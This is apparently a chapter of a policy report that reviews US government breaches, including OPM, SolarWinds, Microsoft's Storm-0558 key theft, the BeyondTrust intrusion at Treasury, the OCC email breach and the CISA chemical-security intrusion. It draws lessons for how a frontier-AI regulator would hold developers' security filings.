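An intelligence service that wants to recruit an insider has to find someone with access to the secret and a way to influence him. OPM's files help with both. They show where a person has worked and whether he has applied for a security clearance. On the clearance questionnaires, applicants also answer questions about money troubles, gambling, illegal drugs and treatment for mental illness, and name relatives, friends and neighbours. A service could pick out an official with heavy debts and offer him money, or threaten to reveal something he had told only the government. It could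 also approach him through a friend named on the form. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", as Inverse reported.

The best-known harm from the breach involved the exposure of CIA officers rather than recruitment. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers were missing from OPM's files. Some of them worked at the American embassy in Beijing, posing as State Department employees. China could have looked for them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen files. Krebs on Security, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason. The withdrawal was a response to that possibility and does not prove that China had identified any officers.

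Recruitment is harder to observe, because a recruited official has strong reasons to hide it and an agency that catches one may never learn how the foreign service chose him. The files also lose value over time as people pay off debts and change jobs, although fingerprints and family ties stay useful much longer.

A foreign service could use the stolen files to recruit an insider at a regulator of frontier AI. Better network security would do little to stop an insider, who logs in with his own card and reads documents he is allowed to read. The main protection is to limit how much any one person can see. AI developers face the same risk, even if no regulator holds their secrets, because some of their employees may once have worked for the government or applied for a clearance, and the stolen files could include theirs.

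The breach is also a reason to take more care with the personal details in company filings. The theft of these details would do little direct harm, but a spy service that also had OPM's files might use the name of a developer's head of security to look up that person's finances and relatives.

A source in the intelligence community told Krebs on Security that if the hackers could copy the clearance files unnoticed for so long, they might also have altered them, for example to grant clearances to people they had already recruited. Ozment testified that the hackers had the kind of access needed to change data. He had no proof that they had done so, and said his colleagues would consider it unlikely.

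## Attacks through shared suppliers: SolarWinds and Microsoft email, 2020–2023

After the OPM breach, agencies tightened logins and monitoring on their own networks. The next major intrusions came through companies whose products the agencies already trusted. In 2020, a Russian intelligence service got into nine federal agencies through an update to their network-management software. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the Commerce Secretary's email.

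### The SolarWinds update

Many agencies used Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. Such software has to communicate with most of a network, so it gives an intruder an excellent starting point.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced the attack in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). According to SolarWinds' chief executive, the attackers broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. They first inserted test code into Orion. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file, and SolarWinds unknowingly distributed the backdoor in several updates that customers could download from late March to early June.

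After a customer installed the update, the malicious file stayed dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection, then collected information about the customer's systems. Some infected systems contacted the attackers' servers. The attackers used what they received to decide which customers to pursue, and could install more malicious software on those customers' systems through the backdoor.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the attackers had compromised fewer than 100. The smaller number is the better measure of the espionage, because the larger one includes all the organisations the attackers could have chosen from.

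A stronger perimeter would have done little to keep the backdoor out, because the agencies' own administrators installed it in an update from the real supplier. Einstein, the government's monitoring programme, could not detect the backdoor because nobody had identified it yet. Prompt patching is normally good advice, but in this case an agency that had neglected its Orion updates that spring was safe from the attack. Cutting Orion servers off from the internet would have helped, since the backdoor was of little use to the attackers if it could not contact them. Commerce had already isolated its export-licensing computers in a similar way after 2006.

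### What the attackers read

A National Security Council official said nine federal agencies had been compromised. Press reports named them as the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, State, Justice and Homeland Security, and NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Federal Aviation Administration.

The attackers seem to have mainly wanted email. After a briefing on the Treasury intrusion, Senator Ron Wyden said they had got into dozens of accounts there and broken into the division where the department's most senior officials work. The staff who review foreign investments belong to the same division, but it is not publicly known whether the attackers read their mail. Commerce confirmed a breach at one bureau, which reporters identified as its telecommunications policy office rather than the export-licensing bureau.

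The Energy Department said the malicious software had reached only its business networks and had not affected its national security functions, including work on nuclear weapons. This is more reassuring about weapons secrets than about company filings held on those business networks.

There is no public evidence that the attackers took such filings, but the agencies' records were too poor to rule it out. Of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, five had seen suspicious activity and 14 had not. Six said they lacked the data to determine what had happened on their networks. The National Security Council counted nine compromised agencies, so some victims apparently either saw nothing in their own records or did not report what they saw.

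### Who found it and who did it

FireEye, a private security firm that then owned Mandiant, discovered the attack while investigating a break-in to its own network, which it traced to the Orion update. It found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after SolarWinds released the first tampered update and as much as 22 months after the attackers entered SolarWinds' network. FireEye announced the discovery in December. If the attackers had not broken into FireEye, they might have stayed in the agencies' networks for much longer.

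In April 2021, the US government publicly blamed the SolarWinds intrusion on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Russia denied responsibility. The accusation was much firmer than anything the executive branch had said about the OPM breach, because the government itself made it and named a particular service.

The attackers were hard to remove. CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected Orion servers, but by then the attackers had obtained legitimate credentials and could return without Orion. In January 2022, GAO warned that they might still have undiscovered access.

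### Moving email to the cloud

In March 2021, while agencies were still looking for the Russian hackers, Microsoft disclosed that other hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, the email software that organisations run on their own machines. The White House later attributed some of these attacks, with high confidence, to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers could install a small program that let them control a server even after its owner had fixed the flaws. All 23 civilian agencies either patched their affected servers or disconnected them, and none reported a major incident.

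Attacks like this are a good argument for cloud email, where the supplier runs the servers and can patch them for everyone at once. The draft *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* expected agencies to keep increasing their use of cloud services and encouraged them to use those services' security features. For an agency like OPM in 2014, which did not have a complete list of its own servers, moving to cloud email would almost certainly have improved security. But one serious failure at the supplier can expose all of its customers.

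### How one key opened the mailboxes

Microsoft had such a failure in 2023. The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the government created in response to SolarWinds.

When someone logs in to cloud email, Microsoft checks the password and any second proof of identity. It then issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts from then on. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords or second proof of identity, because the server treats a valid token as proof that Microsoft has already checked both.

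The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked against a government department in 2023. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key should also have worked only on consumer email, but Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys together without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Business mailboxes therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

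It used this power selectively. In May and June 2023 it got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon.

The Cyber Safety Review Board thought some of the officials' mailboxes probably contained information about American diplomatic and economic policy towards China. Raimondo's department was also restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and a commerce secretary hears from companies as well as diplomats. Her mail could easily have included something a company had told her in confidence, but no public evidence shows that it did or that the hackers were looking for such information.

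The Board linked Storm-0558 to the Chinese government, as did Microsoft and several other sources. The attribution is fairly strong, though it does not identify a particular Chinese service.

### The log that most customers did not have

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert that its security staff called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. State's analysts had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail, and the alert used a log of mailbox access to flag any others. The activity might have been innocent, and the alert had been wrong before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

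Few other victims, if any, could have done the same, because Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, which Commerce did not have. Commerce learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, a week after State's discovery. Microsoft first dated the hackers' access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Commerce then switched on the better logging, which recorded only activity from that point. Microsoft also shared some of its own records, but these were too incomplete for a full assessment of the damage.

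British victims lacked the log too. Microsoft's first advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from people's devices, so the centre spent two days needlessly collecting phones and other equipment.

CISA later simulated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log. But the log alone would not have been enough, because it is very large and few organisations study it in detail. State had three years' experience of looking for suspicious access to mailboxes. A small regulator that bought the licence might still miss the intruder unless it also hired analysts or shared another agency's.

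### The verdict on Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its own key until a customer called. The Board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting off new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

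Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider was involved and that the group used a quantum computer. It suspected a connection with a 2021 intrusion, when the same group entered its corporate network through an engineer who had joined through an acquisition. The group looked for documents about identity systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key.

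Microsoft had sounded more certain in public. In September 2023 it said in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of such a file and admitted this to the Board in November, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Customers had the wrong explanation for six months, and no other company was in a position to investigate the theft.

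Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company took responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. Microsoft had already started a programme called the Secure Future Initiative, and it agreed to give customers the mailbox log without the premium licence. Robert Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve its basic security. Joyce had no obvious reason to flatter Microsoft, since he was a member of the Board that had just criticised it.

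### What the government changed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, partly in response to SolarWinds. The order led to logging requirements for agencies, guidelines for judging the security of suppliers' software, and a standard plan for responding to intrusions. It also addressed contract terms that could stop suppliers from sharing information about threats with the government.

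The White House's budget office followed with a strategy for zero trust, the approach that the House committee's majority had recommended after the OPM breach. The strategy gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals.

Zero trust would have helped more against the SolarWinds attackers than against Storm-0558. An agency that made its systems check every request from the Orion server could have limited how far the intruders got. But those checks depend on the system that confirms people's identities, and Storm-0558 had a key that let it forge identities Microsoft's mail servers would accept.

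The central bodies had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements and part of another five, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Federal Agencies to Complete IT Security Requirements Implementation*. These requirements were largely tasks such as writing guidance, which is easier than rebuilding an agency's network.

Agencies have been slower. In 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, GAO urged the Treasury to deal with 21 open recommendations, some about logging and multifactor login. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that only three of the eight systems fully met three key security practices. GAO told three of the agencies to improve, including the State Department, which had caught Storm-0558.

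In the most recent audit, from November 2026, only five of 22 civilian agencies had addressed all the guidance the auditors checked, according to FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*. Thirteen had recorded their zero-trust progress on all their most important systems, six had done so partly and three not at all. PJ Media's *Report Reveals That Most Government Agencies Were Not Compliant* (2026) listed the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and State among the 17 that fell short. GAO's *Information Security* makes four recommendations to Commerce, including one to document who is responsible for its zero-trust work.

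MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reported a more positive account from Greg Bird, a CISA official, who said the day after GAO published the audit that 90 per cent of the large agencies had begun to adopt zero trust and were well on their way. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can install new tools without documenting them properly. GAO's audit mainly assessed plans and records, so it does not show that intruders could easily enter the 17 agencies or that the other five are safe. Congress heard the same objection to its security grades in 2007. Still, an agency that has not identified everyone and everything on its network will struggle to check them all, and most agencies still did not fully meet the guidance two years after the strategy's deadline.

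The government has also lost people and institutions it would need for this work. Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that around 1,000 workers had left CISA.

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese intrusion into American telephone and broadband networks. The administration ended the membership of all Homeland Security's advisory committees at the same time, so it may not have been targeting this inquiry. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), an activist's blog post, linked the dismissal to later cyberattacks. The link is weak, because the Board investigated intrusions after they happened and did not defend networks.

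The main loss is public knowledge. Without the Board, customers would probably know much less about Microsoft's mistakes, and the company might have left its false explanation uncorrected for longer. Executive Order 14028 had told the Board to review SolarWinds first, but it never published a review of that attack, which is one reason so little is known about what the Russians read. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senator Ed Markey wanted to create a new federal board for AI-driven cyberattacks. His proposal also covers failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI.

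### Suppliers that regulators and developers share

The 2023 intrusion was preventable, but only by Microsoft, because its customers could not inspect how it stored its keys. Cloud companies do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help, so an agency may not know about past flaws in the services it uses. A regulator can insist on good logs, choose its suppliers carefully and keep its most sensitive files out of email, but it still has to take much of its suppliers' security on trust.

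Changing suppliers would not remove the problem. In 2024, intruders reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust, which sells remote-support software. Running its own system is not enough to keep an institution safe either, as the intrusions into the federal courts' filing system show.

Some AI developers depend on the same suppliers as the government. OpenAI, for example, has long used Microsoft's cloud to run its models. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the cloud now holds trade secrets as well as diplomats' correspondence, and that the stolen key could have given access to cloud applications other than email. Storm-0558 may well be interested in both trade secrets and diplomatic correspondence. Google's investigators connected it to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that stole intellectual property from Google, which now develops frontier models.

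An attacker with a similar key might therefore reach a regulator and a developer at the same time, so a secret would not be safe merely because it had stayed with the developer. Giving the regulator a copy would arguably add little risk if the supplier's failure already exposed the developer's original. But a developer that kept its model weights on an isolated system would lose that protection if the regulator put a copy on its ordinary network.

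## Treasury, the bank regulator and chemical plant files, 2023–2025

The 2024 intrusion into the US Treasury also began at a supplier. Hackers whom the US government links to China read documents on the computers of officials who handle sanctions and foreign-investment reviews. In these years, intruders also got into two other agencies that held company files. At a bank regulator, an intruder had access to staff email for about twenty months. At CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, an intruder reached the edge of a system in which chemical companies had described how they guarded their plants.

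### How a support key opened the Treasury's computers

Staff at the Treasury's headquarters got technical help through a remote-support service from BeyondTrust, a security company in Georgia. Such a service lets a technician control an employee's computer from elsewhere to fix it. Anyone who takes over the service can also control the computer and open the files stored on it.

The hackers used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get into a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), which summarised BeyondTrust's investigation. There they obtained a key, a secret code that one program uses to prove its identity to another. The key worked on a second Amazon account, and the hackers used it to reset passwords and get into the remote-support services of 17 customers.

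The first flaw was therefore in software from a supplier to BeyondTrust, the Treasury's own supplier. The Treasury could not have patched it and may not have known that BeyondTrust used the software. BeyondTrust also found and patched two flaws in its own products. SecurityWeek's *China Targeted Foreign Investment, Sanctions Offices in Treasury Hack* suggested in January 2025 that the hackers had used one of these against the Treasury, but in BeyondTrust's later account, the attack began with the other company's software.

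The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) notified Congress that the key had let the hackers override the service's security. Stronger passwords for Treasury employees would probably not have kept the hackers out, just as stronger passwords would not have stopped the hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key in 2023.

### Who noticed, and how late

The Treasury learned of the intrusion from BeyondTrust on 8 December 2024. The company had seen odd activity on one customer's service on 2 December, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 5 December it realised that the attack had reached several customers, and it suspended their services and cancelled the stolen key. The Treasury brought in CISA as soon as it was told, and reported a major incident to Congress on 30 December.

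The hackers had probably been active for up to three months by then. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), prosecutors date the hack to between about September and December 2024. They do not say when the hackers first accessed a Treasury computer, which could have been some time after the operation began.

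The hackers worked outside office hours to avoid detection, and Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* (2025) adds that they left no malware behind. Ordinary security software had little to find because they were using the department's own support tool. But their working hours could have exposed them, since technicians seldom need to open hundreds of computers after the users have gone home. The State Department had caught the Microsoft hackers in 2023 with an alert for similarly unusual access.

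The Treasury told Congress that detailed logs, which it had bought with money set aside for cyber security, were helping its investigation. The logs let it count the computers and files involved, which OPM and Commerce had struggled to do after they were hacked. But the logs did not help it find the hackers while they were still in its systems.

### One hundred computers or four hundred

The first public count of compromised Treasury computers was much too low. Bloomberg's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025), published on 2 January, cited an unnamed American official who said investigators had so far found roughly 100. Two weeks later, *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) used a written Treasury report to put the totals at more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files.

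The two figures come from different stages of the same investigation, so they do not conflict. The later one is more reliable because it comes from the department's own report rather than from an official describing unfinished work. Nothing suggests that the hackers broke into another 300 computers in January. By then the Treasury had taken the BeyondTrust service offline and found no sign that the hackers still had access.

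The figures work out at seven or eight files per computer, which is few for an office machine. Perhaps the hackers chose carefully what to open, or Treasury staff kept most of their documents on servers. Bloomberg's sources thought the hackers had taken whatever they found on the hard drives. The Treasury's report said the hackers focused on the department's role in sanctions, intelligence and international affairs. They may have chosen their targets carefully, then taken whatever was on those people's computers.

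The victims included the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, and two of her most senior colleagues. The hackers opened fewer than 50 files on Yellen's computer. Bleiberg and Tarabay reported that these files were unclassified, although Engadget called them classified in its summary of their reporting.

SecurityWeek, citing The Washington Post, reported that the hackers also targeted the sanctions office and the Office of Financial Research. They read drafts and notes for policy decisions, travel plans, some internal communications and material the Treasury classed as sensitive for law enforcement. They did not get into the email system or classified systems.

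China had an obvious interest in the sanctions papers. In April 2024, Yellen warned in Beijing that the United States would punish Chinese banks that financed trade in military goods with Russia. By January 2025 the Treasury had not sanctioned any Chinese financial firm, so advance notice of its plans would have been valuable.

The hackers also got employees' usernames and passwords. These could have helped with another intrusion even after BeyondTrust cancelled the key, if the employees used the same passwords elsewhere or the Treasury was slow to change them.

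### The foreign-investment files

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The committee's files are the closest this case comes to company secrets. Three unnamed officials told CNN that the hackers had breached systems associated with the committee. The Treasury reported more specifically that the hackers had accessed material on the committee's investigations.

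A notice to CFIUS describes the target company in detail, including its cyber security plan. As a case proceeds, the file grows to include the companies' answers to further questions from officials and the staff's analysis of the risk.

Nobody has publicly reported that the hackers took a company's CFIUS notice. "Material on investigations" could mean a complete notice, a memo about one or a list of pending cases. The Treasury mentioned neither CFIUS nor companies' filings in its letter to Congress.

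The files probably included some information from filings, because officials can hardly write about an investigation without describing the companies and what they do. The encryption on the committee's filing portal would not have prevented this, because the hackers read documents on officials' own computers, where any notice an official had saved to work on would have been readable. The evidence suggests that company information was probably exposed, but it does not establish that a filing was stolen.

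The government's analysis might be more useful to China than the filings. A Chinese buyer who knew which parts of a deal worried the committee could change them before anyone objected, or withdraw before the committee blocked the purchase. The American company would also be harmed if the buyer learned from the analysis that the company was short of money or had no other bidder.

Bloomberg reported that law firms were among the other victims of the BeyondTrust attack. Lawyers often draft CFIUS notices and keep copies, so a company's secrets can leak from its lawyers even if the government's network is secure. It is not known whether any of the affected firms had drafted CFIUS notices.

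### The case against Yin Kecheng

The Treasury blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in its first letter to Congress. China's foreign ministry called the claim "unwarranted and groundless". In a later report, the department identified the group as Silk Typhoon, one of several names security companies use for the same hackers.

On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security (*Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). The Treasury office that imposed the sanctions was one of those the hackers had targeted. The sanctions freeze any property Yin has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with him. They probably make little difference to a man who lives in Shanghai, but they made the government's accusation much more precise by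 naming a person.

In the same announcement, the Treasury also sanctioned a company called Sichuan Juxinhe for the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone and internet companies, which were a separate matter.

On 5 March the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including Yin and an associate, Zhou Shuai. An AP article carried by Fortune (2025) listed the Treasury among the targets of Yin and Zhou's campaign, but the indictments against Yin are too old to cover the Treasury hack. One, from 2018, concerns intrusions at defence contractors and think tanks between 2013 and 2015. The other, from 2023, covers crimes that he and Zhou allegedly committed between June 2018 and November 2020.

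The allegation about the Treasury comes from a separate document, an FBI agent's sworn statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). The agent, Daniel Smith, sought a judge's permission to seize four internet domains and an account for renting servers. He wrote that the FBI had tied the domains and the Treasury intrusion to Yin. Someone using the name "Fork Latin" had opened the account behind the domains in July 2024. Prosecutors added that the servers used in the intrusion belonged to an account that Yin and his associates had set up.

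This is better evidence than the similarities between malware that the House committee relied on in the OPM case, because investigators can try to identify who rented a server. The FBI could still have identified the wrong person, and no court has tested its evidence. A judge needs only probable cause to approve a seizure, which is far less than the proof needed for a conviction. Yin and Zhou are still at large, and the law presumes them innocent. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy suggested that the allegations were a smear.

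It is less clear who the hackers were working for. The Treasury described Yin as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, while the Justice Department described him and Zhou as hackers who worked for profit and sold data to various customers, only some of them linked to the Chinese state. Both descriptions could be right. According to prosecutors, Chinese security services sometimes pay private hackers to attack a particular victim, but in many other cases the hackers break in first and then look for a buyer. One contractor, i-Soon, charged the services about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

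The US government has not said publicly which of these happened at the Treasury. The Chinese state could plausibly have ordered the intrusion, given the offices the hackers chose, but a commercial hacker would also know that Beijing might pay for sanctions papers. A commercial hacker could be worse for a company whose secrets were in the files, because the Justice Department says hackers sold other customers the data the Chinese government did not want, and those customers could include the company's competitors.

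Despite this uncertainty, the attribution is one of the firmest in the record. The government officially named both a person and an intelligence service, which it never did for the OPM breach.

### The bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, supervises more than 1,000 banks with combined assets of over $16 trillion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Its examiners see information about a bank's weaknesses that the bank would not show investors.

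On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC that one of its administrative accounts was interacting unusually with staff mailboxes. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account. By then the hackers had gained access to more than 100 mailboxes and, it is believed, more than 150,000 emails. Finextra dates their entry to June 2023 and S&P Global to May. Either way, they had access for about twenty months, roughly five times the median dwell time Mandiant found in espionage cases.

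The hackers had used a service account, which is meant for software running routine tasks rather than for a person. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the account had administrator-level privileges. Its logins came through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. An agency's own software has little reason to connect that way, so an alert for such logins might have caught the hackers in the first weeks.

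As at the Treasury, the OCC's logs were much more useful for measuring the damage than for preventing it. Nobody at the agency noticed the activity for twenty months, but by April the OCC had identified every affected mailbox, the dates, and the messages and attachments that the hackers had accessed. Mandiant and a second security firm, CrowdStrike, found no sign that the hackers had moved to other systems.

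In a news release, the acting head of the OCC, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised to hold people accountable for any missed internal warnings (OCC, 2025). The agency also said it had tightened its oversight of the contractors who manage its email.

The OCC had read enough of the emails to know that they contained confidential, highly sensitive information from banks about their financial condition, which examiners had used to supervise them. This is firmer evidence about company secrets than there is in the FDIC case, where investigators listed the compromised machines but not the files.

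It had not yet established whether the hackers had also seen descriptions of the banks' defences. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly give the OCC accounts of their cyber security and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Some also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, which can name the secret targets of terrorism and espionage investigations, so a foreign intelligence service that read one could learn that the US was investigating its agent.

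Robertson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the culprit was still unknown, and nobody had publicly linked the intrusion to a state by then. The intruder quietly read the regulator's email for twenty months, which looks more like spying than extortion, since an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. But a criminal could also have used the information to trade in bank shares. The case is therefore only weak evidence of what foreign states do, though it is good evidence of how a regulator can lose company secrets.

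### What the banks did next

The OCC published a notice of the incident on 26 February, two weeks after confirming it. Its officials at first underestimated the size of the breach and did not declare a major incident until 7 April. Some banks learned how serious it was only from Bloomberg's reporting that month. The OCC later offered each bank a list of the email domains in the stolen messages, so that the bank could work out what it had sent to the affected staff.

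Before the results were in, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to people who spoke to Robertson and colleagues. Banking Dive confirmed the JPMorgan pause with its own source and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had done the same. The banks worried that hackers could use a regulator's file on their weaknesses to attack their networks.

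Citigroup carried on as before, and reports differ on why. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that an OCC order had put the bank under tighter supervision than its rivals, which would have made a refusal riskier. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup did not send classified information by email anyway. If the first explanation is right, a regulator's power over a company affects whether the company keeps cooperating after a breach. The second would mean only that Citigroup had less reason to change.

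David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the OCC, called the banks' decision a sign of "a fundamental breakdown" in the agency's authority to examine them. He was probably too pessimistic. The banks had stopped sending copies over the internet, but examinations continued, and the OCC said its on-site examiners could still see the information they needed. In effect, the banks moved the OCC from custody, where the regulator holds its own copy, towards access, where it reads the company's.

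Advisers told S&P Global Market Intelligence that banks could use paper or flash drives instead, but that these were less efficient. An examiner who has to visit a bank to read each document will probably read fewer of them and will find it harder to compare banks. A flash drive also creates another copy that someone can lose.

The OCC could manage partly because it already had examiners inside the largest banks. A new regulator of frontier AI that relied on emailed reports would have no such staff to fall back on if developers stopped sending the reports. It might also depend more on developers' goodwill, since the banks were legally required to submit to examination and some of them still changed what they sent.

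### The chemical plants' security files

For years, American law required companies that kept dangerous chemicals to tell the government how they protected them. Companies filed the details in CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system for an anti-terrorism programme. A site with more than a set quantity of certain chemicals completed a survey of what it stored and how. If CISA judged the site high-risk, the company had to file two more documents.

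The first, a vulnerability assessment, covered the site's critical assets and the features that protected them, including where those features were. The second, a security plan, explained how the company had dealt with the weaknesses and could describe its fences, locks, alarms and cyber security controls. Companies also submitted the names and birth dates of people who wanted access to restricted areas, so the government could check them for links to terrorism.

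Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into a device that connected this system to the internet. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* identifies the device as a remote-access product made by Ivanti. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a machine over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January, took the system offline and cut it off from the rest of the network.

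CISA therefore detected the intruder on its own within about three days, much faster than most agencies in this record. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. All the information in the system was encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys.

Encryption was more useful at CISA than it would have been at OPM, where the hackers had stolen privileged accounts. The CISA intruder controlled a device in front of the database but is not known to have had an account that could open the files. An agency that keeps its encryption keys away from the machines most exposed to the internet has a good chance of protecting its files from this kind of attack, but not from an intruder who logs in as an official.

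In a letter of 20 June, CISA (2024) still warned companies that the intrusion might have led to unauthorised access to the surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, vetting records and user accounts. Even without evidence of theft, the intrusion put enough people and organisations at risk to count as a major incident under federal law.

"No evidence" deserves more weight here than it did after the Commerce intrusion of 2006, because CISA has expert investigators and they were looking within days of the break-in rather than months later. However, they were investigating their own agency, while the OCC brought in two outside firms. The companies waited almost five months for the letter, although The Record had reported the attack in March, as its article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes. If the intruder had copied the security plans, he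 would have had those months to use them before many of the plants knew to change anything.

CISA could not directly warn everyone named in the vetting records because it had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the companies to tell them. An agency that collects less data exposes less in a breach, but it may then depend on others to warn the victims. CISA had limited what it collected but still held some records dating from December 2015.

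CISA has not publicly blamed anyone. The Record asked in March and again in June who was responsible and got no answer. The outlet noted that CISA had warned since 2020 about state-backed hackers, including some linked to China, who exploited flaws in Ivanti's products. Criminals can exploit the same flaws, so the choice of device is weak evidence of who the intruder was.

### Why these files are the nearest precedent for AI

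To judge whether a developer can protect its model weights, a regulator has to ask how it protects them, including who can reach the weights, how the developer watches for intruders and what weaknesses its tests have found. The European Union already asks AI developers for details of their security. The chemical companies' filings are the closest precedent for such reports, because an agency required companies to describe how they protected something dangerous and then stored the descriptions together.

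Banks gave the OCC similar documents, but these were mixed with financial information that a thief might want for its own sake. The chemical files, like a developer's security report, would mainly help a thief plan a second break-in.

Secrecy matters more for a vulnerability assessment than for a security plan. A plan mostly lists measures that are already in place, and if those fail once someone describes them, the developer needs better defences. An assessment identifies the measures that do not yet work. A regulator could reduce the danger by asking for the details of a weakness only after the developer has proved that it is fixed.

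The chemical plant precedent differs from AI in ways that mostly make the AI case harder. Someone who wants to steal chemicals usually has to go to the plant, while a hacker in another country can try to copy model weights remotely. The chemical files described many separate sites, so the loss of one plan would have endangered one plant. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a single folder could describe all of their defences.

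Developers can change many of their defences faster than a factory can change its physical security, but they will do so only if they know that someone has read the file. CISA detected its intruder in three days but took almost five months to send the letter. The OCC did not detect its intruder for twenty months. A developer whose regulator took that long could keep using compromised defences the whole time.

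## Court files, national laboratories and FinCEN, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the public learned of intrusions into the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, the federal courts' filing system, three national laboratories and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions. The evidence of who was responsible is strongest for the laboratories, which hackers had breached in September 2024. By the end of this period, the FBI was also warning about an AI tool that some intruders had used to gain privileged access to a network less than three hours after first targeting it.

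### SharePoint and the nuclear weapons agency

SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents. In July 2025, hackers attacked customers who ran it on their own servers rather than in Microsoft's cloud. They used flaws closely related to ones that Microsoft had tried to fix earlier that month. Microsoft began issuing emergency patches on 20 July.

One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Bloomberg first reported this, citing an unnamed source, and the department confirmed it. The department said the attacks began affecting it on 18 July but reached only a very small number of systems, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud. Bloomberg's source knew of no theft of sensitive or classified information.

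Weapons designs are classified and supposed to be kept on separate networks, so the intruders should not have been able to reach them. But private companies run the weapons plants under contract, and an office server could hold their commercial documents. It is not known whether the affected servers held any.

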